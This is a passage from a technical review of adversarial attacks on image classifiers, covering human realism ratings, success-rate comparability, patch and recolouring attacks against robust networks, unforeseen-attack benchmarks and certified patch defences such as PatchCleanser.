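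Suppose one study finds that real images score 0.3 higher than attacked ones, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.63. Another finds a difference of 0.05, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.13. Both intervals include zero, so neither study has found a significant difference. But only the second is evidence that the ratings are nearly equal, because its interval excludes any large difference.

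Equivalence testing makes this distinction formal. The researcher first fixes the largest gap that still counts as equal, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2 points. If D is the average rating of real images minus that of attacked images, the procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

- The first tries to reject the hypothesis that D is below −0.2.
- The second tries to reject the hypothesis that D is above 0.2.

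The researcher may conclude that the ratings are practically equal only if both tests succeed. In the example, only the second study would pass. A very large study could pass even if it found a statistically significant difference, as long as that difference was too small to matter.

Fazlija and colleagues derived the 0.2 tolerance from their first three studies. For each attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. In the hue and saturation study, the group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, around a mean of 0.92. The tolerance therefore reflects how much such averages vary with the choice of participants, not how large a gap would matter to an attacker.

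### The ratings

| Attack | Success rate | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colour* | | | | |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| *Diffusion* | | | | |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

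The gaps for the colour attacks are 10 to 14 times the tolerance. Even AdvPP, the most realistic attack in the table, has a gap more than five times the tolerance.

Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that people can tell the images apart, just as failing to find a difference does not prove equality. But here the second test gave a p-value of 1.000 for every attack. The p-values of one-sided tests in opposite directions add up to 1, so a test of whether the gap exceeds 0.2 would be highly significant.

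Participants were not very sure about genuine photographs either, giving them an average of about 1 on a scale that goes up to 2. The instructions had warned them that real photographs might be badly lit. They rated real photographs lower when the attacked images came from AdvPP or ACA than with the other attacks, and spent about eight seconds on each image instead of about six. When attacked images are harder to spot, people become more suspicious of the real ones too. The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is therefore a better measure than the rating of attacked images alone.

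Fazlija and colleagues describe Natural Color Fool's images as strongly coloured throughout and cAdv's as having distinct patches of colour. The hue and saturation attack, the oldest and simplest of the three, tended to produce greyish tints and got the best ratings. Its low success rate may have helped its ratings, because participants rated only successful images. The attack succeeded on one photograph in seven, and these may mainly have been photographs where a mild change was enough to fool the classifier.

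The diffusion attacks altered images in other ways. DiffAttack made textures unnaturally smooth and damaged any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA in effect drew a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

Fazlija and colleagues' results suggest a trade-off between success against the network and realism, although they write that the two do not correlate. Their seventh study tested an attack made without access to the target network. It succeeded on only 3.6% of photographs and had the smallest gap, 1.01 points. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.82, where 1 would mean that the more successful attack always had the larger gap. None of the seven was both successful and realistic, but seven attacks are too few to establish a rule.

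### Automatic metrics and GPT-4o

Fazlija and colleagues also scored the six main attacks with eight automatic measures, and the combined ranking was nearly the reverse of the human one. On each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst none. Natural Color Fool, which people rated worst, came first with a total of 31 points. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps in the human ratings, came last with 17 and 11.

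Part of this reversal probably comes from how the measures work. Seven of the eight compare the whole set of attacked images with the whole set of real ones. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the average and spread of a neural network's features over the two sets. Natural Color Fool produced about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP about 240. A set of 240 images can't match the variety of 2,966 photographs from nearly 1,000 classes, however real each one looks. The distance tends to rise as the number of successful images falls: 147 for Natural Color Fool, 548 to 793 for the three attacks with moderate success rates, 1,329 for the hue and saturation attack and 1,865 for AdvPP. Two of the other measures are designed to give better scores to more varied sets. The result is a good reason not to use such scores as evidence of realism, but it doesn't show that garish colours themselves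 improve the scores.

A fairer test is whether a measure that compares each attacked image with its original predicts that image's human rating. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 such measures, including SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ, a neural network trained to judge image quality, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 for the hue and saturation attack, 0.13 for Natural Color Fool and −0.06 for cAdv. SSIM was the worst of the 15 for the hue and saturation attack, at 0.07.

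These correlations are far below the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found between LPIPS and human judgements, but the two studies measured different things. Laidlaw and colleagues asked whether two images differed, which is what LPIPS is meant to estimate. They also averaged over many images for each attack and strength before computing the correlation, which removes most of the noise. In the newer study, each Natural Color Fool image had fewer than two ratings on average, and most of the ratings were near the bottom of the scale. Even a perfect measure would correlate weakly with such data. Sparse, low ratings can't fully explain the weak correlations, though, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and TOPIQ's correlation there was only 0.10.

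Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, rate the images one per request, with instructions based on those for the participants. The last column gives the share of images that GPT-4o put on the correct side of zero.

| Images | People, average | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
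| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o ranked the three colour attacks in the same order as people did and was more confident than they were about real photographs. It did much worse on the subtler diffusion attacks and, on average, rated AdvPP's images as real. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with 50 people. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a first screening. If GPT-4o flags an attack's images, the attack has probably failed, but images that it rates as real may still look wrong to people.

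### Do the ratings refute the original papers?

The ratings have different implications for each of the three colour attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran claimed only that people would still recognise the objects after a shift in hue and saturation. The ratings do not test that claim, because nobody asked the participants what the images showed. For the same reason, the study did not test whether any of the attacks preserved the images' labels.

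cAdv's results depend heavily on which network it attacks. Bhattad and colleagues made their images for an ordinary ResNet-50, and the attack produced the label they wanted almost every time. Against the norm-trained network, it caused an error of any kind on only 30.8% of photographs. The attack keeps adjusting its colour hints until it fools the network, so a more resistant network should require larger changes. The choice of photographs probably also made the changes larger, since Fazlija and colleagues favoured those that the network classified most confidently. They note that the examples in the original paper also have colour patches, but less pronounced ones. Those examples may have been the best ones, or the ordinary network may have needed less recolouring. The ratings therefore show that cAdv's images look modified when they have to fool a robust network, but not how people would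 have rated the images from the original test.

The choice of target network explains less of Natural Color Fool's low rating. Most of the change comes from its library of real colours, not from the final adjustment to fool the network, so the change should be large whatever the target. The attack also fooled the norm-trained network easily, with a success rate of 92.2%. The average rating of −1.69 is therefore fairly strong evidence that colours from real scenes do not make a recoloured photograph look real.

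Fazlija and colleagues argue that their findings are not specific to one network. They ran the attacked images through four ordinary classifiers, a ResNet-50 and three vision transformers, and counted how many each image fooled. This count had almost no correlation with the human ratings, with coefficients between −0.03 and 0.08 for the three colour attacks. But all these images had been made to fool the norm-trained network. The check shows that images which transfer well look neither better nor worse than the rest, but it can't show how the images would have looked if the attacks had targeted an ordinary classifier. Testing that would require running the same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and having people rate the results in the same way.

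The participants were also looking for edits. The advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions said to treat unnatural colouring as a sign of modification, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice less. The ratings are still valid as a measure of realism, but they don't measure how often a recoloured image would arouse suspicion in use.

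Other limits seem less serious. All the photographs came from ImageNet. The participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africa was overrepresented. However, the differences between age groups were much too small to close the gaps. Averages also hide variation between images, and an attacker who can make many images may need only one that looks real.

Fazlija and colleagues did not test ColorFool, which protects skin and sky, or ReColorAdv, which limits how far each colour moves, so there are no comparable ratings for either. They did not test patches either. An ordinary patch pasted into an image file would presumably score close to −2. The flower patches of Doan and colleagues would be more interesting to test.

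### Later studies

Newer tests have not settled the question about ordinary classifiers, and some still use the older method. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which attacks systems that use product pictures to make recommendations, showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of original and attacked images for five seconds each. It treats a score close to 0.5 as a sign that people can't tell the images apart, but doesn't run the equivalence test needed to support that conclusion.

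*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) comes closer to the stricter design. Its attack, AIR, changes the lighting in a portrait to disrupt face-swapping software. Participants all used the same monitor in the same room, which removes the differences between screens that affect online studies. Each participant saw 100 images one at a time, for two seconds each, and scored their visible flaws from 1 to 5. The set contained 25 originals and 25 images from each of three attacks. AIR's changes were less noticeable than those of the other two attacks, but this is a much lower standard than being practically equal to an unaltered photograph.

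## How patch and recolouring attacks compare with norm-bounded ones

Undefended classifiers are a poor test of which attack is strongest, because almost every attack defeats them. Noise, ReColorAdv and PatchAttack can each reduce such a classifier's accuracy to 3% or less. When published success rates differ by more than a few points, it is often because the attacks were tested under different rules. Classifiers that already resist one kind of attack make a better test, and researchers have tried noise, patches and recolouring on several of them.

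### Three questions about a success rate

Mahmood and Rathbun propose a check on whether two published success rates are comparable. They ask three questions about how a paper counts a success:

- Must the classifier give a wrong label (or, in a targeted attack, the chosen label)?
- Must the attack finish within a fixed number of queries?
- Must the altered image lie within a fixed norm distance of the original?

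They write the answers as a list of ones and zeros. For example, [1, 0, 1] means that the label must be wrong and the change must respect a norm limit, but the attacker may use any number of queries. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack meets every condition marked 1. An extra condition can only remove successes, so a paper that adds one can report a lower rate for the same attack.

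Their example compares two query attacks on the network Inception-v3. Square Attack has a success rate of 92.2% and ZO-ADMM has one of 100%, so ZO-ADMM looks better. But Square Attack's list is [1, 0, 1], with an L2 limit of 5, and ZO-ADMM's is [1, 0, 0]. ZO-ADMM tries to keep its changes small, but its success rate includes every misclassified image, however large the change. If one in ten of those images lay more than 5 from the original, ZO-ADMM would score 90% under Square Attack's rules and the ranking would reverse. (Elsewhere in the survey, Mahmood and Rathbun give ZO-ADMM's rate as 98%, which doesn't affect the argument.)

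Some papers give no success rate. For GeoDA and qFool, two attacks with the list [0, 1, 0], the published figures are median L2 distances after 1,000 queries, about 8 and 16 on ResNet-50. These distances do not measure how many images fooled the network.

### PatchAttack and ColorFool under the same test

Mahmood and Rathbun give PatchAttack and ColorFool the same list, [1, 0, 0], so the two attacks' success rates should be comparable. PatchAttack's rate is at least 99.7% on ImageNet, while ColorFool's is 22.3% on ImageNet and 41.5% on CIFAR-10.

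The PatchAttack and ColorFool figures are not directly comparable, because the three questions don't cover the attacker's access. PatchAttack queried the network it was attacking, while the ColorFool figures are for images made by attacking ResNet-18 and then tested on ResNet-50. When ColorFool queried ResNet-50 directly, it succeeded on more than 90% of images from each dataset. Mahmood and Rathbun note that the low rates come from transfer and suggest that a query-based version might do better. ColorFool is already query-based, so most of the gap between the two attacks comes from which ColorFool result was put in the table.

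The list for PatchAttack also contains a mistake. Mahmood and Rathbun mark the attack as having no query limit, but Yang and colleagues capped queries at 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones, so the list should be [1, 1, 0]. The cap makes little difference to untargeted attacks with textured patches, which usually needed far fewer queries, but it matters more for single-coloured patches.

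PatchAttack, ColorFool and ZO-ADMM all correctly get a zero for the norm limit, but the zero is easy to misread because the test doesn't account for limits on area or colour. One version of PatchAttack may add at most eight patches, each covering 2% of the picture, so it can cover at most 16%. ColorFool must keep skin, sky, plants and water within their natural colour ranges. ZO-ADMM's success rate has no comparable restriction.

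Subtracting the accuracy left after an attack from 100% can also give a misleading success rate, because it counts images that the network got wrong before the attack. The 99.7% for PatchAttack was calculated this way, from the 0.3% accuracy left on ResNet-50. Mahmood and Rathbun's own formula excludes these images and gives 99.6%. The difference is trivial here, but it can be large on a resistant network. If an attack lowers accuracy from 61.6% to 45.5%, subtracting from 100% gives a success rate of 54.5%, although the attack changed only 26% of the correct answers.

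### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires at least the same classifier, goal, access and number of queries. The classifier alone can determine the result. PPBA, another query attack in the survey, succeeded on 96.6% of images against ResNet-50 and 67.9% against Inception-v3 under the same L-infinity limit of 0.05.

The evaluation should then vary the attack's strength and plot the results as a curve. For patches, the curve would show success rate against the area covered, at a fixed query budget, because an attacker can use fewer queries by covering more of the image. In Yang and colleagues' targeted attacks on ResNet-50, patches of 2% covered 7.8% of the image in total and took 15,728 queries on average, while patches of 10% covered 15.4% and took 3,747. Both versions produced the target label on more than 97% of images, so a paper that reported only one could make the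 attack seem to need either little area or few queries.

For recolouring, the curve would plot the attack's success against the limit on colour changes. Testing at a single limit can mislead here too, since ReColorAdv defeats an undefended network at its usual limit of 0.1 but is much weaker at 8/255. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem with Elastic, an attack that warps the picture. A network trained to resist L2 changes seemed well defended against small warps, but larger warps showed that its resistance had not transferred to Elastic.

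These curves still have different horizontal axes, and no formula converts a patch of 3% into a colour shift of 0.1. The attacks can instead be compared by plotting success against how visible the changes are or how realistic the images look. Laidlaw and Feizi did this for noise and recolouring using the LPIPS distance, but LPIPS averages over the picture and so understates how visible patches are. Human ratings would treat all three attacks alike. They also show when a high success rate is misleading because the changes are obvious. Natural Color Fool, for example, nearly always fooled a norm-trained ResNet-50, but people rated its images as clearly modified.

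### A norm-trained network against patches

In 2020, Yang and colleagues tested PatchAttack on the leading norm-based defence for ImageNet at the time. The defence was a ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues had trained on norm-bounded adversarial examples, with added layers to smooth its internal features. The table gives results for untargeted patch attacks.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left | Area covered | Queries, average |
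|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6% | – | – |
| PGD, 10 steps | Full | 55.7% | Whole image | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | Full | 45.5% | Whole image | – |
| Plain coloured patches | Scores only | 0.0% | 0.48% | 9,287 |
| Textured patches of 4%, up to four | Scores only | 1.6% | 4.71% | 919 |

The network had been trained against norm-bounded noise, and an attacker with full access to it changed about a quarter of its correct answers using 100 steps of PGD. Plain coloured rectangles changed all of the correct answers, even though the attacker saw only the network's scores and altered about 240 of each picture's 50,176 pixels. The training therefore gave no useful protection against an untargeted patch.

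The PGD attacker had to stay inside the kind of norm ball that the network had trained on, and the patch attacker did not, so the results don't show that patches are that much stronger than noise in general. Yang and colleagues also quote the PGD results without stating the norm limit or the attacker's goal, both of which affect how much accuracy survives.

Plain coloured patches fooled the norm-trained network more easily than they fooled ordinary networks. On the four ordinary networks that Yang and colleagues tested, the patches had to cover between 4.1% and 6.2% of the picture, roughly ten times as much as on the norm-trained network. Norm training may have caused this difference, but there was no ordinary ResNet-152 for comparison. The norm-trained network also started with lower accuracy, so the correct label may often have had only a narrow lead.

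Targeted attacks had mixed results:

| Targeted attack | Target rate, ordinary ResNet-50 | Area | Target rate, norm-trained ResNet-152 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coloured patches | 25.9% | 18.45% | 38.3% | 6.39% |
| Textured patches of 2%, up to ten | 97.6% | 7.80% | 84.0% | 9.73% |
| Textured patches of 4%, up to ten | 99.7% | 9.97% | 94.6% | 13.40% |

Against the norm-trained network, textured patches had to cover more of the picture and still succeeded less often. Plain patches succeeded more often than before, with a third of the area. The training seems to have made the network slightly less responsive to borrowed textures and more responsive to blocks of colour. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Later patch attacks, such as CamoPatch, have also defeated norm-trained networks.

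### Trained networks against recolouring

Recolouring gives nearly the opposite result. In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks on different attacks and then tested each one against all of them. They used ReColorAdv, L-infinity noise of up to 8/255, and StAdv, which moves parts of the picture by small distances.

They also tested a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its scores change within the norm ball. This network had a larger architecture than the others, so its row is not strictly comparable with theirs. The table gives accuracy, and the ReColorAdv results are for the stronger CIELUV version of the attack.

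| Trained on | No attack | Colour | Noise | Spatial | Colour and noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Spatial | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
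| Noise, with TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

Every network was more accurate under recolouring than under noise. The TRADES network, which was trained against noise but not against ReColorAdv, was 59.2% accurate under ReColorAdv and 53.6% accurate under noise. The RGB version of ReColorAdv did even less damage. It lowered the TRADES network's accuracy only from 84.4% to 81.3%, although it can change every colour value by about three times the noise limit.

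Leaving the norm ball therefore does not by itself make an attack stronger. A larger limit helps a recolouring attack, but the attack must change all pixels of the same colour in the same way, and on these networks that restriction weakened it more than the larger limit strengthened it. The spatial attack also leaves the ball, but it was much stronger than noise against the TRADES network. An attack's strength depends on how freely the attacker can change the image and whether training covered those changes. A patch attacker can change a small region in any way, and norm training covers only small changes there.

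Resistance also carried over in only one direction. Networks trained on noise were slightly more accurate under recolouring than networks trained on recolouring itself (50.6% against 45.8%), but training on recolouring left just 5.7% accuracy under noise. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that resistance carries over between these two attacks because both change pixels in place, while the spatial attack moves features around, but this doesn't explain the asymmetry. A likely reason is that a noise attack can change pixels in any combination of directions, so the network has to become less sensitive to nearly all of them, including those that recolouring can use. Training on recolouring requires the network to become less sensitive to far fewer directions.

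Recolouring is more dangerous when combined with other attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi combine attacks by applying them one after another and searching for all their settings at once. Adding recolouring to noise lowered the TRADES network's accuracy from 53.6% to 22.0%, and adding the spatial attack lowered it further to 5.7%. The spatial attack accounts for most of that last result, since noise and spatial changes without recolouring already lowered accuracy to 8.6%.

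Training on combined attacks did not solve the problem. The network trained on colour, noise and spatial changes together had 3.6% accuracy under all three, lower than the TRADES network. The true accuracies may be lower, because the search for the strongest attack was imperfect. For a network trained on colour and noise together, accuracy rose from 4.1% under noise and spatial changes to 4.6% when the attacker could also recolour. This would not happen if the search always found the best settings, because an extra option cannot make the best attack weaker.

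### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Designers of a defence usually know which attack it will be tested against. Kang and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA benchmark to test classifiers on attacks that their designers should not have used in training: L1 noise, elastic distortions, changes to a JPEG file's frequency components, and artificial fog, snow and striped texture (Gabor noise). The benchmark optimises each attack against the classifier, placing fog, for instance, where it does the most harm.

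To compare attacks this different, Kang and colleagues measure each one's strength by how well a specialised defence copes with it. They first train networks on attack A itself. The best accuracy that any of these networks achieves against A at size ε is the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε). They then choose six sizes for each attack:

1. Find the largest size that barely affects a specialised network. On ImageNet-100, this means that its accuracy stays within 3 points of 87%, the level for unattacked images.
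2. Find the smallest size that either pushes a specialised network below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.
3. Double the size repeatedly from the lower end to the upper, and compute the ATA at each step.
4. Keep the six sizes whose ATA values come closest to those of the L-infinity attack.

The score of a classifier M against attack A is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

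where Acc is M's accuracy under the attack. Suppose the specialised networks reach 85, 80, 70, 55, 40 and 30%, which adds up to 360, and M reaches 80, 70, 40, 20, 6 and 0%, which adds up to 216. M then scores 60, or 60% of what training on the attack would have achieved. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six unforeseen attacks.

Kang and colleagues used these scores to test what L-infinity training does at different limits:

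| Training limit, out of 255 | Accuracy, unaltered | Score against L-infinity noise | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against norm-bounded attacks helps against unforeseen attacks, but only up to a point. As the limit rises from 4 to 16, the network becomes more resistant to noise and less resistant to everything else, so a test that used only noise would show an improvement. Training on L2 changes did better, reaching 50.7. Training on L2 and L-infinity changes together reached 50.9 but took twice the computation.

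A much revised version of the paper, from 2023, has the same title and a new first author. In it, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, expand the collection to nineteen attacks and use eight of them for the main score. Every attack has the form

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where A is a fixed effect and δ holds its settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The attacker is inside a norm ball again, but the norm measures the settings of the effect and not the change to the pixels. PGD can therefore search it in the usual way. Each attack has three strengths, and Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human participants that the middle one leaves the content recognisable.

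The new score, UA2, is the plain average of a classifier's accuracies under the eight attacks at the middle strength. It is simpler than the old score but no longer corrects for how hard each attack is to resist, so how comparable the attacks are depends on how well Kaufmann and colleagues chose the strengths.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
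| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2, large vision transformer | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 46.2% |

In this table, low robustness to norm-bounded attacks doesn't always mean low robustness to unforeseen ones. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training, gets every image wrong under PGD but has a UA2 almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity noise. DINOv2 has the highest UA2 even though PGD easily defeats it. These networks differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one choice. The effect of norm training is clearer among the three ResNet-50 networks, where it raises UA2.

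The scored attacks in both versions of the benchmark exclude ordinary patch attacks and ReColorAdv. The closest to a patch is Kaleidoscope, in the last column, which lays coloured polygons over the picture and optimises their colours and the brightness of their edges. L-infinity training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.1% to 15.6% under the snow attack, but only from 0.0% to 0.7% under Kaleidoscope. This is consistent with the PatchAttack result, in which blocks of plain colour defeated a norm-trained network.

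Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) do include ReColorAdv in *MultiRobustBench*, which tests 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. For each attack, they compare every network with the best one, as Kang and colleagues do, so a network with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the best has 60%. They report both the average score over all the attacks and the lowest score.

Defences have made progress on average, but every one of the 16 networks did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. The lowest score is harsh by design because it depends on the strongest attacks. It is also closer to what a defender faces, because an attacker who knows the network's weakness will not pick attacks at random.

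Dai and colleagues distinguish defenders who know all, some, or none of the attacks they will face. In their example of the last case, a defender prepares for imperceptible changes but is attacked with a patch.

### Training on many attacks at once

If resistance doesn't carry over reliably from one attack to another, a defender can try to train on all of them. But computing 21 attacks for every batch takes about 21 times as long as computing one, and the attacks also interfere with each other. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, started from a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity noise and trained it further on one attack after another, for three passes through the data each. Over all pairs of attacks, the losses in resistance slightly outweighed the gains. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved the network's resistance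 to most of the others, but training on most of the others reduced its resistance to norm-bounded attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi's table shows the same asymmetry for noise and colour.

Wang and colleagues explain the losses by drift. Training on one attack moves the network's parameters in a direction that suits it, and if they move too far, the network loses what it learned from earlier attacks. Frequent switching between attacks limits the drift. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, therefore picks a new attack for every training step:

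1. For each attack, estimate from recent losses how quickly training on it is improving resistance to it.
2. Estimate how training on it has affected the losses under the other attacks.
3. Add a bonus for attacks that the program has rarely chosen, since its estimates for those are unreliable.
4. Draw one attack at random, favouring those with high totals, and train on it.

This treats the attacks as a bandit problem, like a set of slot machines with unknown payouts. The 21 attacks include three norm-bounded ones, a shift in hue and saturation, and most of Kaufmann and colleagues' collection, but no patch with freely chosen content. The table gives CIFAR-10 results after ten passes through the data. The three norm-bounded attacks together count for half of the average. The training times are averages over three datasets.

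| Choice of attack at each step | Accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.9% | 33.5% | – |
| Fixed order | 82.9% | 51.2% | 2,375 s |
| Random, fixed probabilities | 84.6% | 51.4% | 2,387 s |
| Calibrated Adversarial Sampling | 85.3% | 51.8% | 2,408 s |
| All 21, reconciling conflicts | 84.4% | 52.1% | 47,824 s |

Training on many attacks raised average accuracy under attack by about 18 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The program's four methods of choosing attacks gave results within a point of each other. Using all 21 attacks at every step took twenty times as long and gained almost nothing. When Wang and colleagues added the attacks in groups, each group raised the overall average but slightly lowered resistance to norm-bounded attacks.

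These results are consistent with the tiny gain that Kang and colleagues found from joint training, because Kang and colleagues tested on attacks that the network had never seen, whereas Wang and colleagues tested on the same 21 types that they had trained on. The 18-point gain in the Wang study is therefore evidence that a network can learn many known attacks at once, but not that it can handle a new one. The study's main results are also averages over attacks applied one at a time. Accuracy would fall below 51.8% against an attacker who can choose the best attack for each image, or recolour a picture and then add noise to it.

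## Which guarantees are possible against patches and colour changes

Accuracy under a known attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) report in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that stronger attacks later broke several patch defences, including Hayes's method of blanking out clusters of influential pixels. According to Levine and Feizi, Chiang and colleagues cut the accuracy of another defence, then the best available for ImageNet, to 14%.

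Certified accuracy avoids this problem. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no attack in the threat model can change the label. If a defence has a certified accuracy of 60% against 32 by 32 pixel patches, it labels 60% of the test images correctly whatever the attacker puts in the square and wherever the square goes, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. The other 40% may or may not be vulnerable, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

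### Free content, finite positions

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values in a stored image, so nobody can test every patch. But the patch fits into a 224 by 224 image in only 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. If a defender hides the whole patch, its content no longer matters, so a proof only has to cover every position. Hiding part of an image does not help in the same way against norm-bounded noise, because the rest of the image is still altered.

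Chiang and colleagues published the first certified patch defence in 2020. It used interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel in the patch with the whole range from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of every value the network computes from it. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method suits only small networks. Against a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, it had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and an accuracy of 47.8% on unaltered images. Levine and Feizi hid parts of the image instead and reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% and an accuracy of 83.8% on unaltered images.

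### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masks

The defence in *PatchCleanser* works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with square masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the distance s between masks and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉, m = p + s − 1

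where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start every 33 pixels, except the last, which sits against the edge. A mask that starts at column 33 hides columns 33 to 96, and so hides any patch whose left edge lies between columns 33 and 65. The next mask takes over at column 66. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks.

The defence then classifies the image as follows:

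1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these two-mask labels match the label that the first mask gave alone, return it.
3. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

One round of masking would not be enough. Suppose the classifier outputs "cat" under 30 masks, "fox" under four and "dog" under two. One of the masks hides the patch, but the defender can't tell which, and the attacker may have caused two of the three labels.

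The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels the unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. To see why, let M be a mask that hides the patch. Once M is in place, the attacked image is identical to the unaltered image under M, so the classifier labels it correctly, with or without another mask on top. The defence could return a wrong label in three ways, and M rules out each of them:

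- All the labels in step 1 agree on a wrong answer. This cannot happen, because the label under M is right.
- A wrong label passes the test in step 2. This cannot happen either, because M is among the second masks and gives the right label, which breaks the agreement.
- The defence reaches step 3 and the most common label is wrong. In that case M disagreed with the majority in step 1. Every second mask on top of M gives the right label, so step 2 would already have returned it.

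To certify an image, the defender needs its true label and must check 666 masked images, 36 with a single mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with a pair of masks. Classifying an image usually takes far fewer evaluations, because the defence stops after step 1 if all 36 labels agree, as they usually do on an unaltered image.

With the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the undefended network's. Those were the best results in 2022. The best earlier defence had a certified accuracy of 26.0% and an accuracy of 54.6% on unaltered images. For a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 89.1%. The defence took about 0.67 seconds per ImageNet picture. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified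 accuracy was only 44.3%, because each mask had to be larger and hid more of the object.

Certification requires the classifier to be right even when more than the patched area is hidden. Each 64-pixel mask covers four times the area of the patch, and two are applied at once. Some images must fail this test even though no patch on them would fool the defence.

### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi's 2020 defence shows the classifier only one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time. The strip can start at any column and wraps around at the edge, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 strips. The classifier labels each strip, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

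A patch can change only the votes of strips it touches. If the strips are b pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, it touches at most m + b − 1 strips. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, this is 50. Each vote the attacker changes can take one vote from the leader and give one to its rival, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. If "dog" has 150 votes and "wolf" has 45, "dog" still wins by at least 100 to 95. With 140 votes to 50, the attacker might change the result to 90 to 100.

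There are only 224 strips, so a defender can check them all and get an exact guarantee. The older defence against scattered pixel changes had to rely on random samples, because it classified handwritten digits from 45 of their 784 pixels and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose those 45.

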